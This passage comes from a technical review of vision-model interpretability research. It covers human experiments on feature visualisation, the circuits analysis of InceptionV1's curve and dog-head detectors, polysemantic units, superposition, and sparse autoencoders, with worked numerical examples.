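Elimination probably doesn't explain why photographs beat optimised images in the 2020 experiments. Photographs also did better in the two conditions without weak references, where participants had nothing to eliminate.

Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active, and in the other, they described the feature in words. The features were directions from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. The study compared six vision transformers and collected about 13,400 usable responses from 377 people.

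On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, a ViT-B trained on labelled images had a median score of 86. Four foundation models of the same size (general-purpose models trained on very large collections) scored between 71 and 80. Descriptions of their features also agreed less with each other and with the images. So the finding that newer models are not easier to interpret also held for a different task and for directions instead of units.

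Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, although DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task. Borowski and colleagues had also found that people differed greatly in how intuitive they found the same optimised images. A researcher's feeling that a visualisation makes sense is therefore weak evidence that it does.

Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 on the clicking task. This correlation is based on only six models, and the 2023 study found no reliable link between localised activation and how easily people could predict single units. In the new tasks, every participant saw an optimised image (made with MACO), nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

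### How a network processes an optimised image

One possible reason optimised images help less than expected is that they excite a unit in a different way than photographs do. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the final layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. For a class such as cat, it compared the activations that the optimised image and photographs of cats produce in every earlier layer.

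For each layer, they measured the similarity between two images by the rank correlation of their activations. They then rescaled it:

score = (*r*_optimised − *r*_different) / (*r*_same − *r*_different)

Here *r*_optimised is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, *r*_same is the average for two photographs of one class, and *r*_different is the average for photographs of two different classes. If these were 0.34, 0.50 and 0.30, the score would be (0.34 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.2. The score is 1 if an optimised image of a cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

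The score stayed close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. But the scores were also low in layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should have something in common with cats. They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

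The measurements support a narrower conclusion, that an optimised image is a poor stand-in for a photograph when tracing how the network reaches its answer. The score of 0 comes from comparing two photographs, and any two photographs share colours, lighting and fine texture that an optimised image may lack. An optimised image of a cat could therefore contain some of the right features and still score no higher than a photograph of a pizza. It could also show a real cause of the unit's response while leaving out much of what a photograph contains. The check covered only class units, not the hidden units that circuits researchers usually study.

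Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything while barely changing how it classifies photographs, so an outside auditor should not rely on the visualizations.

### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The same paper contains a mathematical argument about the limits of the method. Let *f*(*x*) be a unit's activation for an image *x*, where all pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1. Suppose feature visualization works perfectly, finding the images that produce the highest and lowest possible activations, *f*_max and *f*_min. Someone who knows these two images and their activations wants to predict *f*(*x*) for some other image.

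Without using the images at all, the reader can guess the midpoint between *f*_max and *f*_min. This guess is never off by more than

(*f*_max − *f*_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activation from its two extreme images can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any unit and any method, there is another unit with the same two images on which the method's error is at least this large for some input. The reader also can't always tell from the images whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

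Even very simple units can have this problem. Take two units that each look at two pixels:

- unit A: *f*(*x*) = 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂
- unit B: *f*(*x*) = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂

Units A and B take two-pixel images as input. Each has its highest activation, 1, when both pixels are 1, and its lowest, 0, when both are 0, so their visualizations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), unit A's activation is 0.9 and unit B's is 0.1.

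Knowing that a unit's activation never falls as any pixel gets brighter, or that its function is convex, is not enough to guarantee correct predictions from optimised images. A guarantee is possible if the function is known to be constant, or to be a straight line with a single input. If the reader knows that activation changes only slowly as the image changes, they can at least use the optimised images to tell whether the activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

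These results assume that the prediction must hold for every possible image, including random noise, though people usually care about photographs. They also assume that the reader sees only one image for each extreme, rather than the diverse sets that Olah and colleagues recommend. The results also depend on which images are allowed. If images had a fixed length, as in Erhan and colleagues' work, the image for unit A would be mostly *x*₁ and the image for unit B mostly *x*₂, so the two would be easy to tell apart. Deeper units are not linear, so fixing the length doesn't fix the method in general.

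The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that optimised images will help, but they could still help most of the time. This fits the experiments, in which people did reasonably well on photographs from the extremes of a unit's range and much worse on those slightly further in, where knowing the extremes is less informative.

### The case for using them anyway

Olah and colleagues, who support feature visualization, wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they checked their interpretations against photographs. On this view, an optimised image suggests a hypothesis, which researchers then have to test with other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with dataset examples.

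The experiments give limited support to the idea that photographs and optimised images complement each other. In the occlusion task, people who saw five photographs and four optimised images did no better than those who saw nine of either kind. But crowd workers typically spent less than ten seconds on a trial and had no way to check a guess. A researcher might look at an optimised image, suspect that a unit responds to fur rather than dogs, and search for photographs of fur without dogs. None of these tasks measured how useful optimised images are for suggesting such hypotheses.

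The available measurements show little benefit from general expertise, so they offer little support for another defence of these images, that reading them takes practice. Borowski and colleagues compared 10 people who knew convolutional networks, most of whom had also worked with feature visualization, with 13 who did not, and found no significant difference. With groups this small, a modest advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. In the occlusion study, the two lead researchers also did the task. They had designed it and saw the same photographs several times, but they were only 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers.

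These experts knew the methods but had not studied the particular units in depth. The circuits researchers, by contrast, spent long periods on a small family of units, such as curve detectors, and compared the optimised images with photographs and with the network's weights.

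## Curve detectors: a circuit read from the weights of InceptionV1

An optimised image or a Network Dissection label describes what a unit responds to, but not how the network computes that response from the layers below. The circuits project, a series of short Distill articles led by researchers at OpenAI, aimed to find out what each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units responds to, and then work out what the weights between them compute.

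Researchers can read the first layer's weights directly because they apply to red, green and blue pixel values. In later layers, weights apply to the outputs of other units, so researchers have to work out what those units respond to before they can interpret the weights. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares interpreting a network to reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled form. Units, or combinations of them, are like the program's variables, and the weights are like the instructions that set their values.

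### Three claims about networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, based the project on three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activation space, and often to single units.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The article calls this universality.

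The researchers called the claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong. The circuits project could also continue if its third claim were wrong. But if every network had its own features, studying InceptionV1 would reveal little about other networks.

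Many researchers doubted even the first claim. They suspected that a supposed dog detector might respond to a texture that often occurs on dogs, or that units with clear meanings mattered less than the rest. The circuits group therefore looked for a feature it could test unusually thoroughly, and chose curves. Curve detectors are only slightly more complex than edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts. Artificial curves are easy to draw, and the units are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace their inputs all the way back.

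### Testing whether the units detect curves

The study focused on ten units in module 3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. They respond somewhat more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour.

A unit said to "detect curves" may respond to the curves themselves or to something that merely accompanies them. It may respond to curves of many sizes and colours or of only a few, and it may also respond to something unrelated. The researchers used different experiments to address these possibilities.

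Researchers first optimised images to excite each unit. The results always showed curves, even with a diversity term that pushed the images to differ from one another. If a unit responded about equally to curves and to, say, fur, some of its images should have shown fur. The images are also evidence that curves cause the response, but they show only what excites a unit most, which is a poor guide to what produces moderate activations.

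The researchers also sampled ImageNet photographs at every level of activation for unit 379, one of the ten. They looked at the unit's value before the ReLU, which averaged about −200 and was positive in only 11% of cases. Negative values show how far the unit is from being active, and this information is lost when the ReLU sets them to zero.

| Value before the ReLU | Typical image content |
|---|---|
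| Highest | Clear curves in the unit's preferred orientation |
| Slightly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no arcs, or curves turned by about 45 degrees |
| Most negative | Curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

If another common feature also activated the unit, but only moderately, images of it should have appeared in the middle of this range. The gradual change from good curves to poor ones suggests that the unit responds to a single feature, which the images contain to varying degrees.

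One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves with an opposing orientation. Activation levels differed fairly clearly between these categories. The strongest activations were nearly always for curves, but they are extremely rare. When the unit is active, it is usually only weakly active, and he could see no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly.

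Whether the unit still counts as a curve detector depends on how much weight weak activations should get. The researchers multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs, which gives its contribution to the unit's average output. An activation of 50 at 10% of positions contributes 5 to the average, as does an activation of 500 at 1% of positions. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's output.

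The remaining 45% is for images he had placed in the other two groups. The researchers attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the unit. Labelling was difficult because, after looking at hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could not always tell a faint curve from an illusion. The 55% figure depends on one person's labels for one unit, and no one had set a threshold for success in advance.

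Attribution helped settle some doubtful cases. Many of the images that most excite unit 379 show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To find which part of an image excites it, the researchers multiplied the activation of every unit in the previous module, 3a, by the weight connecting that unit to unit 379. For example, three units with activations of 10, 4 and 6 and weights of 3, 1 and −2 contribute 30, 4 and −12. The researchers then optimised an image to show what the contributing units respond to. For the clocks it showed the curved rim, and for many images labelled as unrelated it showed subtle curves that the labeller had missed.

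This is good evidence against the clock explanation but weaker evidence that the missed curves were there, because a picture made from units that respond to lines and curves will tend to contain lines and curves.

Photographs of curves also contain other things that could activate a unit, so the researchers tested each unit on generated drawings of curves with different radii and orientations. The best drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, although they contained no clocks, fur or other objects. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. The units also responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to straight edges at certain angles, which are in effect curves with an infinite radius.

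That tolerance suggested the units might respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line matched a tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when the angle looks most like the curve. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded off the corner. The units therefore respond to both angles and curves, but more strongly to curves.

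In the drawings, barely visible changes in a curve's radius or orientation could change the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" therefore describes these units' usual behavior well, but it does not predict their exact response to a given curve.

Finally, the researchers tested the family as a whole by rotating photographs that excite one unit. As that unit's response faded, the next unit's rose, which would be unlikely if the ten units detected different things that merely looked alike in the optimised images. The researchers concluded that the family spans all orientations, but their measurements showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units, which respond to curves in two orientations, partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps.

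Together, these experiments are strong evidence that curves cause the units to respond and that each unit responds most strongly to its own orientation. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a unit could still have another trigger if that trigger is rare or has only a weak effect.

### How the weights build a curve detector

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. The layers after the first combine edges into lines, and the third convolutional layer has units for small, tight curves. Module 3a has broader curve detectors, but they also respond weakly to a curve rotated by 180 degrees. The curve detectors in module 3b don't have this second response.

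The most informative step is from 3a to 3b. A 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects each early curve detector in 3a to each full curve detector in 3b. When the two units prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights form the shape of the curve itself, surrounded by weights close to zero or slightly negative. The 3b unit therefore responds to short pieces of curve at the right positions, each aligned with the tangent of the larger curve. It also receives input from line detectors.

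When the early unit prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. As a simplified example of their effect, suppose a unit responds to an arch shaped like the top of a circle and receives input from three points along it. Each short piece of arch adds 2, each piece curving the other way subtracts 2, and the unit has a bias of −3.

| Image | Pieces at the three points | Sum with bias | Activation | Activation without inhibition |
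|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long arch | arch, arch, arch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Short arch | arch, none, none | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wavy line | arch, reversed, arch | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed arch | reversed, reversed, reversed | −9 | 0 | 0 |

The negative weights keep the unit from responding to the wavy line, so it responds only to the long arch. The reversed arch gives the lowest sum, which matches the photographs for unit 379, where opposing curves produced the most negative values.

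If the early and late units prefer slightly different orientations, the positive weights tend to be stronger on the side of the curve where the early unit fits better. The detector for an arch turned by 45 degrees has the same pattern of weights as the original arch detector, also turned by 45 degrees. The circuits researchers call this equivariance. Convolution guarantees that a filter works the same way at every position, but the architecture doesn't force the network to learn rotated copies of a filter. The network learned these copies during training, and someone who understands one detector in the family largely understands the others.

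The next layers use the curve detectors to build units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. These later connections also support the interpretation of the units in 3b as curve detectors. If those units responded instead to something that often occurs with curves, it would be surprising to find them connected to circle detectors by weights arranged in a circle.

This account is a simplification. Each curve detector also has many small weights that the researchers could not explain. The 5×5 grids are the product of two convolutions, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels and the 5×5 convolution that follows it, and they leave out the ReLU between the two.

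Another unexplained feature of the units is that they respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. This could help the network recognise fur or wheels with spokes, or it could be a side effect of how the earlier layers suppress repeating textures. The researchers had several hypotheses but didn't favour any of them.

### Writing the weights by hand

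If the researchers had understood the algorithm, they should have been able to write it themselves. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that fills in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in a set of curve detectors. The program places positive and negative weights without training, by the rules the researchers had read from InceptionV1. It builds line detectors from edges, and curve detectors from lines and earlier curves.

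In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed the same drawings of curves to the artificial and natural units. They report that the artificial units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

This is a demanding test of the explanation, because a wrong one would be unlikely to yield working curve detectors after five layers, even though people can find a plausible explanation for almost any grid of weights. The test doesn't prove the explanation is complete, since the comparison used drawings in which only a few properties varied. The small unexplained weights might matter more for photographs, which have colour, shading and clutter.

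The researchers also replaced the original units in the network with the artificial ones. According to Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, this mostly recovered the original performance, though Nanda gives no figure. He estimates that the circuit has around 50,000 weights, and warns that his expertise is in language models, not image models.

Even a precise accuracy figure would need a baseline, which is the network's accuracy without the curve detectors. Earlier ablation experiments showed that removing a single unit often barely affects overall accuracy, so the network might do fairly well without any curve detectors. If accuracy is 70% with the original units, 68% with them set to zero, and 69.5% with the artificial ones, the replacement has recovered three quarters of the lost accuracy. That is much more informative than knowing that 69.5% is close to 70%.

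Nanda lists several ways to extend the test, including writing curve detectors that also handle colour and measuring how much performance they recover. Another is causal scrubbing, which replaces the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the network's behaviour should hardly change. He expects causal scrubbing to be difficult for images, because it is hard to change one property of an image without changing others.

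### Dog heads facing left and right

The curve circuit lies early in the network. To show that deeper circuits could be understandable too, Olah and colleagues described one that spans four layers and recognises dog heads.

The circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. At each stage, units in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. The pathways then converge on units that respond to a dog's head facing either way. The positions of the weights fit this interpretation. For example, a unit for a head with a neck is excited by a head detector only on the side where the head should be.

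The inhibition affects what the final units respond to. If *l* and *r* are the evidence for a head facing left and right, a simple version of the circuit computes

ReLU(*l* − *r*) + ReLU(*r* − *l*)

The result is 1 when there is clear evidence for one direction, such as *l* = 1 and *r* = 0, and 0 when the evidence for both is equal. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts would therefore excite this unit less than a properly arranged head. The researchers were surprised that training had found this more elaborate solution, since a network could have ignored the arrangement.

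The evidence is much thinner than for curves, and is mainly optimised images, photographs and the layout of the weights. Olah also reports in his slides that removing the unit for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This confirms that the unit matters for such images, but not that the rest of the pathway works as described. Some information about eyes and snouts also reaches the final units by more direct routes.

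The researchers could test curve detectors with thousands of simple drawings, but the equivalent test for dog detectors requires a three-dimensional model of a dog's head. They planned to test their account of the dog circuit in a later article by editing the weights, but no later article in the series was about that circuit.

### Curve detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet. They also found a less familiar feature, the high-low frequency detector, in all four networks. It responds to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often occurs where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. The team also saw a couple of low-level features recur in Inception-v3, in networks trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet, and in plain convolutional networks that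 they trained themselves.

The simplest features recur most reliably across networks. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, another article in the series, reports that the first layer of every vision model its researchers had examined consists mostly of edge and colour-contrast detectors. These detectors are messier in InceptionV1 than in other networks, perhaps because it predates some techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

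The researchers called their evidence that curve detectors recur across networks "anecdotal". They identified similar units in each network and displayed them side by side, but did not measure how similar they were. They pointed out that a correlation between units would not be enough to show that they are the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could be active on nearly the same photographs. As a better test, they proposed first establishing what the units respond to in each network and then checking whether the same pattern of weights connects them.

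A third article on curve detectors was meant to compare them across models, but the series contains only two, one on the detectors' behaviour and one on their weights. In his 2023 talk, Olah said the group had found curve detectors in every vision model it had looked at. That is encouraging, but the circuits that produce them may still differ between models.

There is some support from biology. When researchers tested the units of a convolutional network the way neurophysiologists test neurons, they found many that were selective for curved boundaries. Their selectivity approached that of example neurons in V4, an area of the primate visual cortex. Curved boundaries are common and useful for recognising objects, so brains and networks may well arrive at similar detectors independently.

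However, this argument gives little reason to expect universality for features that are less useful or more task-specific. Olah noted in 2020 that some models trained to play Atari games mostly didn't seem to develop features with a clear meaning. Universality is therefore best supported for edges, reasonably supported for curves and high-low frequency boundaries, and an open question for features such as dog heads.

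### Objections to studying a network unit by unit

The most obvious objection is the amount of work. The researchers expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, and it has only ten of the network's roughly 10,000 units. They replied that the basics of a family are usually clear within seconds from its optimised images and photographs, and that they had understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance. They were right about curves, but first impressions are least reliable for the unfamiliar features deeper in the network. Participants in the prediction experiments were also often confident when they were wrong.

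In his slides, Olah treated scaling as an open problem. He suggested grouping circuits into larger parts that people could understand as a whole, or studying only the differences between a new network and one they already understood.

Another worry is that the researchers chose cases that happened to work. One would expect a vision network to detect curves, and a determined search through 10,000 units might turn up convincing examples of almost anything. The best answer is that the group also surveyed whole layers. The guided tour sorts all 1,056 units of the first five layers into groups and gives readers access to the weights, partly so they can check for cherry-picking. The survey also turned up features that the researchers say they would not have expected, such as the fifteen units in module 3a described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*.

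The survey covers only the early layers, where the evidence is best. According to Olah's slides, the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage of early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 units in the survey, about 850 of the 3,000 are in those layers, and the other 2,150 or so are only about a quarter of the units in the rest of the network. These figures are the group's own assessment, and few of the units can have been studied nearly as closely as the curve detectors.

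Units are harder to interpret one module later. Unit 406 of module 4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other orientations. Judging from photographs, it seems to detect the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The researchers called it a tilted circle in three dimensions and admitted that this choice was partly subjective. Some units are polysemantic, meaning that no single description fits them.

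The field also had no agreed standard for deciding when an explanation is good enough. Some researchers wanted a benchmark, and others preferred to test whether explanations help people. Olah and colleagues suggested studying networks as biologists study organisms and making claims that an experiment could refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. This is a good principle, and the handwritten curve detectors come close to meeting it. But whether their approximate match counts as a success depends on how close it had to be, and the 55% for unit 379 also depends on a threshold.

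### Finding circuits automatically

To trace a circuit by hand, a researcher typically picks a unit, finds the units in the previous layer with the largest weights to it, and works out what they respond to. The circuits group found the parts of a car detector this way. The procedure is impractical for large networks and can miss an effect that many small weights produce together, so later researchers looked for ways to automate the search.

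*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* starts from an output unit, such as the one for a particular category, and removes connections that contribute little to it. The researchers then measure how well the remaining circuit does the unit's job, which they call circuit substitution accuracy. The median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. The overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%.

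Removing connections often improved the score. It peaked at 188% of the full network's score, with a median of 13.3% of the connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network uses inhibition to manage competition between pathways, and that pruning removes some of the interference.

However, a circuit that performs better than the original is not a faithful copy of it. In the curve circuit, inhibition was part of the explanation because it prevented responses to shapes that only partly resembled the preferred curve. If pruning removes this kind of inhibition, the remaining circuit may recognise its category well and still be a misleading explanation of how the whole network tells categories apart.

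The automatic method identifies a small set of connections that is enough for a task, with a score that others can reproduce. Someone still has to work out what the units in that set respond to and why the weights have the values they do, which are the questions the circuits researchers asked about curves.

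## Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders in InceptionV1

Unit 55 of module 4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that these share a visual pattern, because the images they optimised to excite the unit show separate features, namely a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. By contrast, one unit that Mu and Andreas studied responded to cradles, buses and fire escapes, which were linked by vertical rails. The circuits researchers considered polysemantic units like unit 55 a major challenge to their project.

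Polysemantic units make weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that can't be considered separately. For example, a later unit that detects racing cars might have a weight of 2 from the cat-and-car unit and a weight of −2 from a fur unit. A cat's face activates both earlier units to a level of 1, so the sum is 0. A car activates only the first, also to a level of 1, so the sum is 2. The later unit therefore responds to cars and not to cats, but someone who read only its weight from the cat-and-car unit would conclude that cats excite it too. To interpret that weight, a researcher has to know how every other connected unit responds to the same images.

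### A car detector spread over dog detectors

Module 4c of InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars fairly cleanly, responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The weights into the next layer spread the car signal over several units that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, rather than concentrating it in another car unit.

Olah and colleagues called this mixing of cars and dogs in the same neurons superposition. They believe it lets the network use fewer units for cars and keep the rest for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still recover which one is present from the pattern of activity. They argued that the mixing is not accidental, because the network had already separated cars from dogs before combining them. The circuit shows that the network could distinguish the two, but the claim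 that it combines them to save units is a guess that a single circuit can't confirm.

### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers now usually reserve the word superposition for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane. The features are car, dog and cup, and their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for car, (−0.5, 0.87) for dog and (−0.5, −0.87) for cup. The layer stores the sum of the directions of whatever is in the image. Taking the dot product of the stored vector with a feature's direction, then applying a ReLU, reads that feature back.

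| In the image | Stored vector | Dot products (car, dog, cup) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Car and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A car lowers the readings for dog and cup by 0.5 each. This interference does no harm when the car is alone, because the ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros. When a car and a dog appear together, each halves the other's reading. When all three appear, their directions cancel and the layer stores the same vector as for an empty image, so no later computation can distinguish the two cases.

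How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of images, independently of the others, only about 1% of the images with any feature have more than one. The layer represents the other 99% correctly, whereas a layer that gave each feature its own axis would have to leave one feature out. If each feature is present in half of the images, 57% of the images with any feature have more than one, and sharing axes works badly. Features that are usually absent are called sparse. Most things a photograph classifier has to recognise are sparse, since few photographs show a car and fewer show both a car and a dog.

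Interference can also be weaker in a wide layer. For *d* directions in *m* dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine whose size is no smaller than

√((*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1)))

For three directions in a plane this gives 0.5, so the arrangement above is the best possible. For 1,024 directions in a layer of 512 units, the minimum is only about 0.03.

The ReLU in the readout is essential. Shi and colleagues show this by storing two features in one dimension, a car as 1 and a dog as −1. One ReLU can read the positive values and another the negative ones. If each feature is present in 1% of images, these readings explain 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only half, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a feature.

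### Polysemantic units without superposition

Units can also be polysemantic when a layer has enough units to give each feature its own. Suppose two units store only two features, car along (0.71, 0.71) and dog along (0.71, −0.71). Unit 1 responds equally to cars and dogs, so it looks like a unit in superposition. But the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. An image with both a car and a dog gives activations of (1.41, 0), whose dot product with each direction is 1. The feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the unit axes, and undoing that rotation would give each feature its own unit.

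No rotation can do this in the three-feature example, because a plane has only two axes. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features rather than by how the units respond. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

The car circuit shows a feature spread over units that also do something else, which doesn't establish superposition by this definition. The same thing could happen in a layer with more dimensions than features if the features were rotated relative to the units. A pure rotation is less likely in InceptionV1 than in a layer without a ReLU, because its units form a privileged basis, but the weights of one circuit can't rule it out. To establish superposition, researchers would need to find the directions of many features in the layer and check whether they overlap.

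### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Olah and colleagues hoped in 2020 that someone could "unfold" a network into a larger one in which each unit had a single meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this for one layer at a time. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe a simple version. An encoder turns the layer's activation vector **x** into a longer list of numbers, **z**:

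**z** = ReLU(*W*_enc **x** + **b**)

Each number in **z**, called a latent, is the strength of one learned direction. A decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up those directions:

**x**′ = Σ *z*ᵢ**d**ᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions **d**ᵢ to minimise

‖**x** − **x**′‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations. The second penalizes the total size of the latents, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

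Without the penalty, an SAE could just copy the units. For example, the stored vector for dog is (−0.5, 0.87). An SAE whose directions point both ways along each axis can rebuild it perfectly with latents of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. An SAE with a direction for dog rebuilds it just as well with a single latent of 1. If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.137 and 0.1. Training therefore favors the dog direction without using any labels, only because that direction lowers the penalty on a common input.

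The penalty also makes the SAE slightly understate how strongly a feature is present. With the dog direction, a latent of 0.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a total of 0.0975, which is less than the total of 0.1 for a latent of 1. Doubling the length of **d**ᵢ and halving *z*ᵢ would also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers either fix the lengths at 1 or multiply each latent by the length of its direction before applying the penalty.

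A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions at a time. Its loss does not include the network's output, so the next layer may not use those same directions.

### New curve detectors in the early layers

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the network's first five layers, which the circuits group had surveyed unit by unit. The activations came from ten positions in each ImageNet training image, and training continued until each SAE had processed five billion activation vectors. Each SAE learned more directions than its layer had units, from twice as many in the first layer to eight times as many in modules 3a and 3b.

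Gorton reduced the computation in two ways. Most positions in a photograph, such as those in the background, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. Gorton also trained the SAEs for modules 3a and 3b on only one branch each, the 3×3 and 5×5 branches respectively, where the known curve detectors are concentrated. Gorton reasoned that a feature will usually stay within the branch whose filter size suits it best. These SAEs would miss any feature spread across branches, and they model weak activations less closely than strong ones.

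Gorton also found that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 contained small errors in a normalisation step that significantly changed the model's behaviour. The study used a corrected version so that the units would match those in the circuits articles.

Gorton judged what a direction responds to using an optimised image and photographs from ten equal intervals between zero and the direction's highest activation. One direction in the second layer responded to a brightness gradient, from light on one side to dark on the other. The unit that contributed most to it was unit 44, which the circuits group had been unable to categorise. The SAE divided the unit's activity among directions for brightness gradients at several angles, for colour contrasts and for more complex edge patterns.

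The SAE also split some units that already seemed clear into separate directions. Unit 376 of module 3b, for example, responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side. The SAE represented it with two directions that respond to boundaries at the same angle, one for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur.

Gorton tested the learned curve directions more strictly, using the same kind of curve drawings as the circuits group. Some directions closely matched the known units. Others responded strongly to curves at orientations to which no unit was clearly tuned, filling several gaps in the known family of curve detectors.

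This is good evidence that the layer contains more precise information about curves than its individual units suggest, but weaker evidence that the network has additional curve detectors in the circuits group's sense. An SAE is trained only on the activations of units, so some units must already respond to curves in the gaps between preferred orientations. Suppose a curve midway between the preferred orientations of two units excites each to 0.7. Describing this with two latents of 0.7 gives a sparsity penalty of 1.4 before multiplying by λ, while using a single latent for a new direction halfway between the units gives 0.99. The penalty therefore favours the new direction, even if the next layer treats the activity as two partial responses. Because orientation varies continuously, an SAE with more latents might keep dividing it into finer steps.

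The clearest example of a unit splitting is unit 359 of module 3b, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The circuits group had already suspected that it was polysemantic. Of the three SAE directions most strongly linked to it, two each detected one of the curves, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell, while those of the two single-curve directions rose.

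The trend fits Gorton's suspicion. However, a stronger penalty changes which descriptions have the lowest loss, and there is no independent reason to think the strongest of the three settings gives the most accurate description. A test of the next layer would be more informative. If the network uses the two curves separately, some later units should have large weights for one and small weights for the other.

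Gorton calls the study "a very early report" and presents its results as examples that seemed representative but had not been tested systematically. The study does not report how many directions were interpretable or how much of each layer's activity the SAEs failed to reproduce.

### Measuring how crowded a layer is

Bereska and colleagues used SAEs to estimate the amount of superposition in a layer instead of naming its features. They calculate each latent's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, then convert the shares into an effective number of features:

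*F* = e^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The degree of superposition is *F* divided by the number of units. In a layer of two units, if four latents have equal shares of the activation, *F* is 4 and the ratio is 2. If one latent has 70% and the other three have 10% each, *F* is about 2.6 and the ratio is 1.3. Latents that are rarely or weakly active therefore count for less.

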